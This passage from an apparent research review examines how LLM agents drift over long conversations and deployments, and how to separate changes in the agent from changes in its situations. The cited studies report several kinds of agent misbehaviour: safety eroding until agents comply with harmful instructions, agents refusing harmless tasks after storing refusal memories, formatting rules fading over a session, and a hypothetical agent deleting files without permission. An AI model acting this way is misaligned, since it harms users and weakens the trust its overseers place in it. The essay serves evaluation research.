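In conversation, the user's next message is partly a reply to the agent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how closely a model's internal activity resembles that of its usual assistant character. In conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed close to this character when a simulated user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in how close the next response was to this character.

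Much of this movement may therefore come from a changing mix of messages, as users confide more or ask stranger questions. But the model's earlier replies may have encouraged those messages. Sending one of the late messages at the start of a fresh conversation would show how much the earlier turns affected the model's reply. The problem is greatest when a model talks to a copy of itself, since nearly everything it responds to then comes from the same model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of such a conversation.

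A tester could find out whether an agent is creating its own situations by saving copies of it early and late in its deployment, starting both from the same point in the same task, and letting them run. If the late copy gets into more failing tasks, the agent is at least partly causing the change in its mix of situations.

### Whether memory belongs to the agent

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so only the text it receives changes during a run, including its memory and the record of what it has done so far. For a single short task, it makes sense to count memory as part of the situation. But if everything that changes counts as part of the situation, then by definition an agent with fixed weights and instructions can't drift. If an agent starts deleting files without asking because of notes it has collected over six months, its owner is unlikely to accept that the agent is the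 same as before.

The strongest evidence for counting memory as part of the agent comes from Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They let 50 agents, each with a written personality description and a memory it kept itself, communicate freely on three simulated social platforms. Then they swapped memories or personality descriptions between a strongly authoritarian agent and each of twenty ordinary ones. Either swap moved the recipient's results on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. When they exchanged two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved as the other had, starting with the next turn.

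Memory thus influenced these agents about as much as their assigned personalities did. But the donor was an extreme case, and an ordinary agent's memories might have less effect. Influence alone also doesn't show that memory is part of the agent, since a user's message influences an agent without being part of it.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini began with a description of itself as careful. Tallam replaced this with a decisive one, let the agent store memories of users who wanted quick, confident answers, and then restored the original description. Another model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The exact share is unreliable because the experiment used only five tasks.

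By the definition of drift, this agent drifted if its memory counts as part of it, because it responded differently to the same tasks. But the memories recorded what users wanted, so its brisk answers may have been a sensible response to its circumstances. Tallam did not include an agent that kept its careful description while storing the same users' wishes. That comparison would have shown whether the decisive description contributed to the lasting change.

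A tester can run the same scenarios twice, once with the agent's current memory and once with its original memory restored. If the old behavior returns, the change in memory caused the new behavior, and the tester can report that the agent with its memory has changed but the model has not. If the old behavior doesn't return, something else has changed. For example, the provider may have replaced the model but kept its name.

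### Studies of change over long runs

A 2024 study shows why later researchers needed better designs. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes and answer questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th. They tested nine models. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of 40 scales, compared with only 7 for the much larger 405B version. Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models invented details about their lives and then treated these as facts about themselves. But the themes changed between questionnaires, so each set of answers followed a different conversation. The study also measured only self-reports, and the models it tested are now old.

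Several later studies keep the situation the same. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave 12 models formatting rules and had them investigate a simulated computer fault. It made the same request for a final report after 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required reference number. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. If the session's history counts as part of the agent, this is good evidence that agents drift, and that the drift differs between models and rules. We don't know whether a rule about asking permission would fade in the same way.

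Other studies retest agents as their memories grow.

- *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding agent's rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45% after it had stored strategies from earlier work. Another agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a retest at round 50 would have missed the problem.
- *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that memories of past refusals made agents safer on harmful tasks but less successful on harmless ones, apparently because they refused too much. A retest with harmful tasks alone would have shown only the improvement.
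- *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a simulated household agent whose developers froze its memory after every 20 training episodes and retested it on the same 90 episodes. It went from overcautious to safe and efficient, which is drift for the better.

Retests like these measure changes in how an agent responds, but not changes in its mix of situations, because the tester chooses the scenarios. Separating the two fully also requires a log of what the agent encountered and did between tests. Alisch and colleagues come closest to having both. They copied every agent at 11 checkpoints over 65 hours and gave the copies the same tests outside the simulation, where testing couldn't affect the run. They also recorded all contact between agents and repeated the whole simulation ten times. The agents began by contacting many others and ended with a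 few regular partners, so an agent that is formal with strangers and relaxed with friends would have seemed to grow more relaxed even if it treated each group the same way throughout. The tests were personality questionnaires, but a researcher could use the logs to compare how each agent treated strangers early and late in the run.

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also have suitable logs, from *MicroVerse*. Their 25 agents compete for water on a grid, and the program records the agents' surroundings, their actions and the identities they write for themselves. So far, Ng and colleagues have analyzed changes in these identities but not in conduct. In one set of three runs, only three of the 25 agents survived the run with the easiest conditions, and none survived the other two runs. Deaths can change a group's average even when no agent changes. If half the agents in a group ask for permission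 80% of the time and half 20%, and the second half die, the average rises from 50% to 80%. Researchers therefore have to follow the same individuals throughout.

Evidence from agents working with real people is scarcer. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 473 sessions, of six types, in which 80 older adults talked with a voice assistant over three days. The assistant left out required steps more often than it strayed from the plan. Each person had about six sessions, so the type of session probably changed from day to day. A difference between the first day and the third could therefore come from a change in the assistant or from the change in session type. Comparing early and late turns within one type of session would be more informative.

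*Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for agents that drift. The figure comes from a simulation, so the paper has no observed changes in behavior to attribute to drift or to a changed mix of situations.
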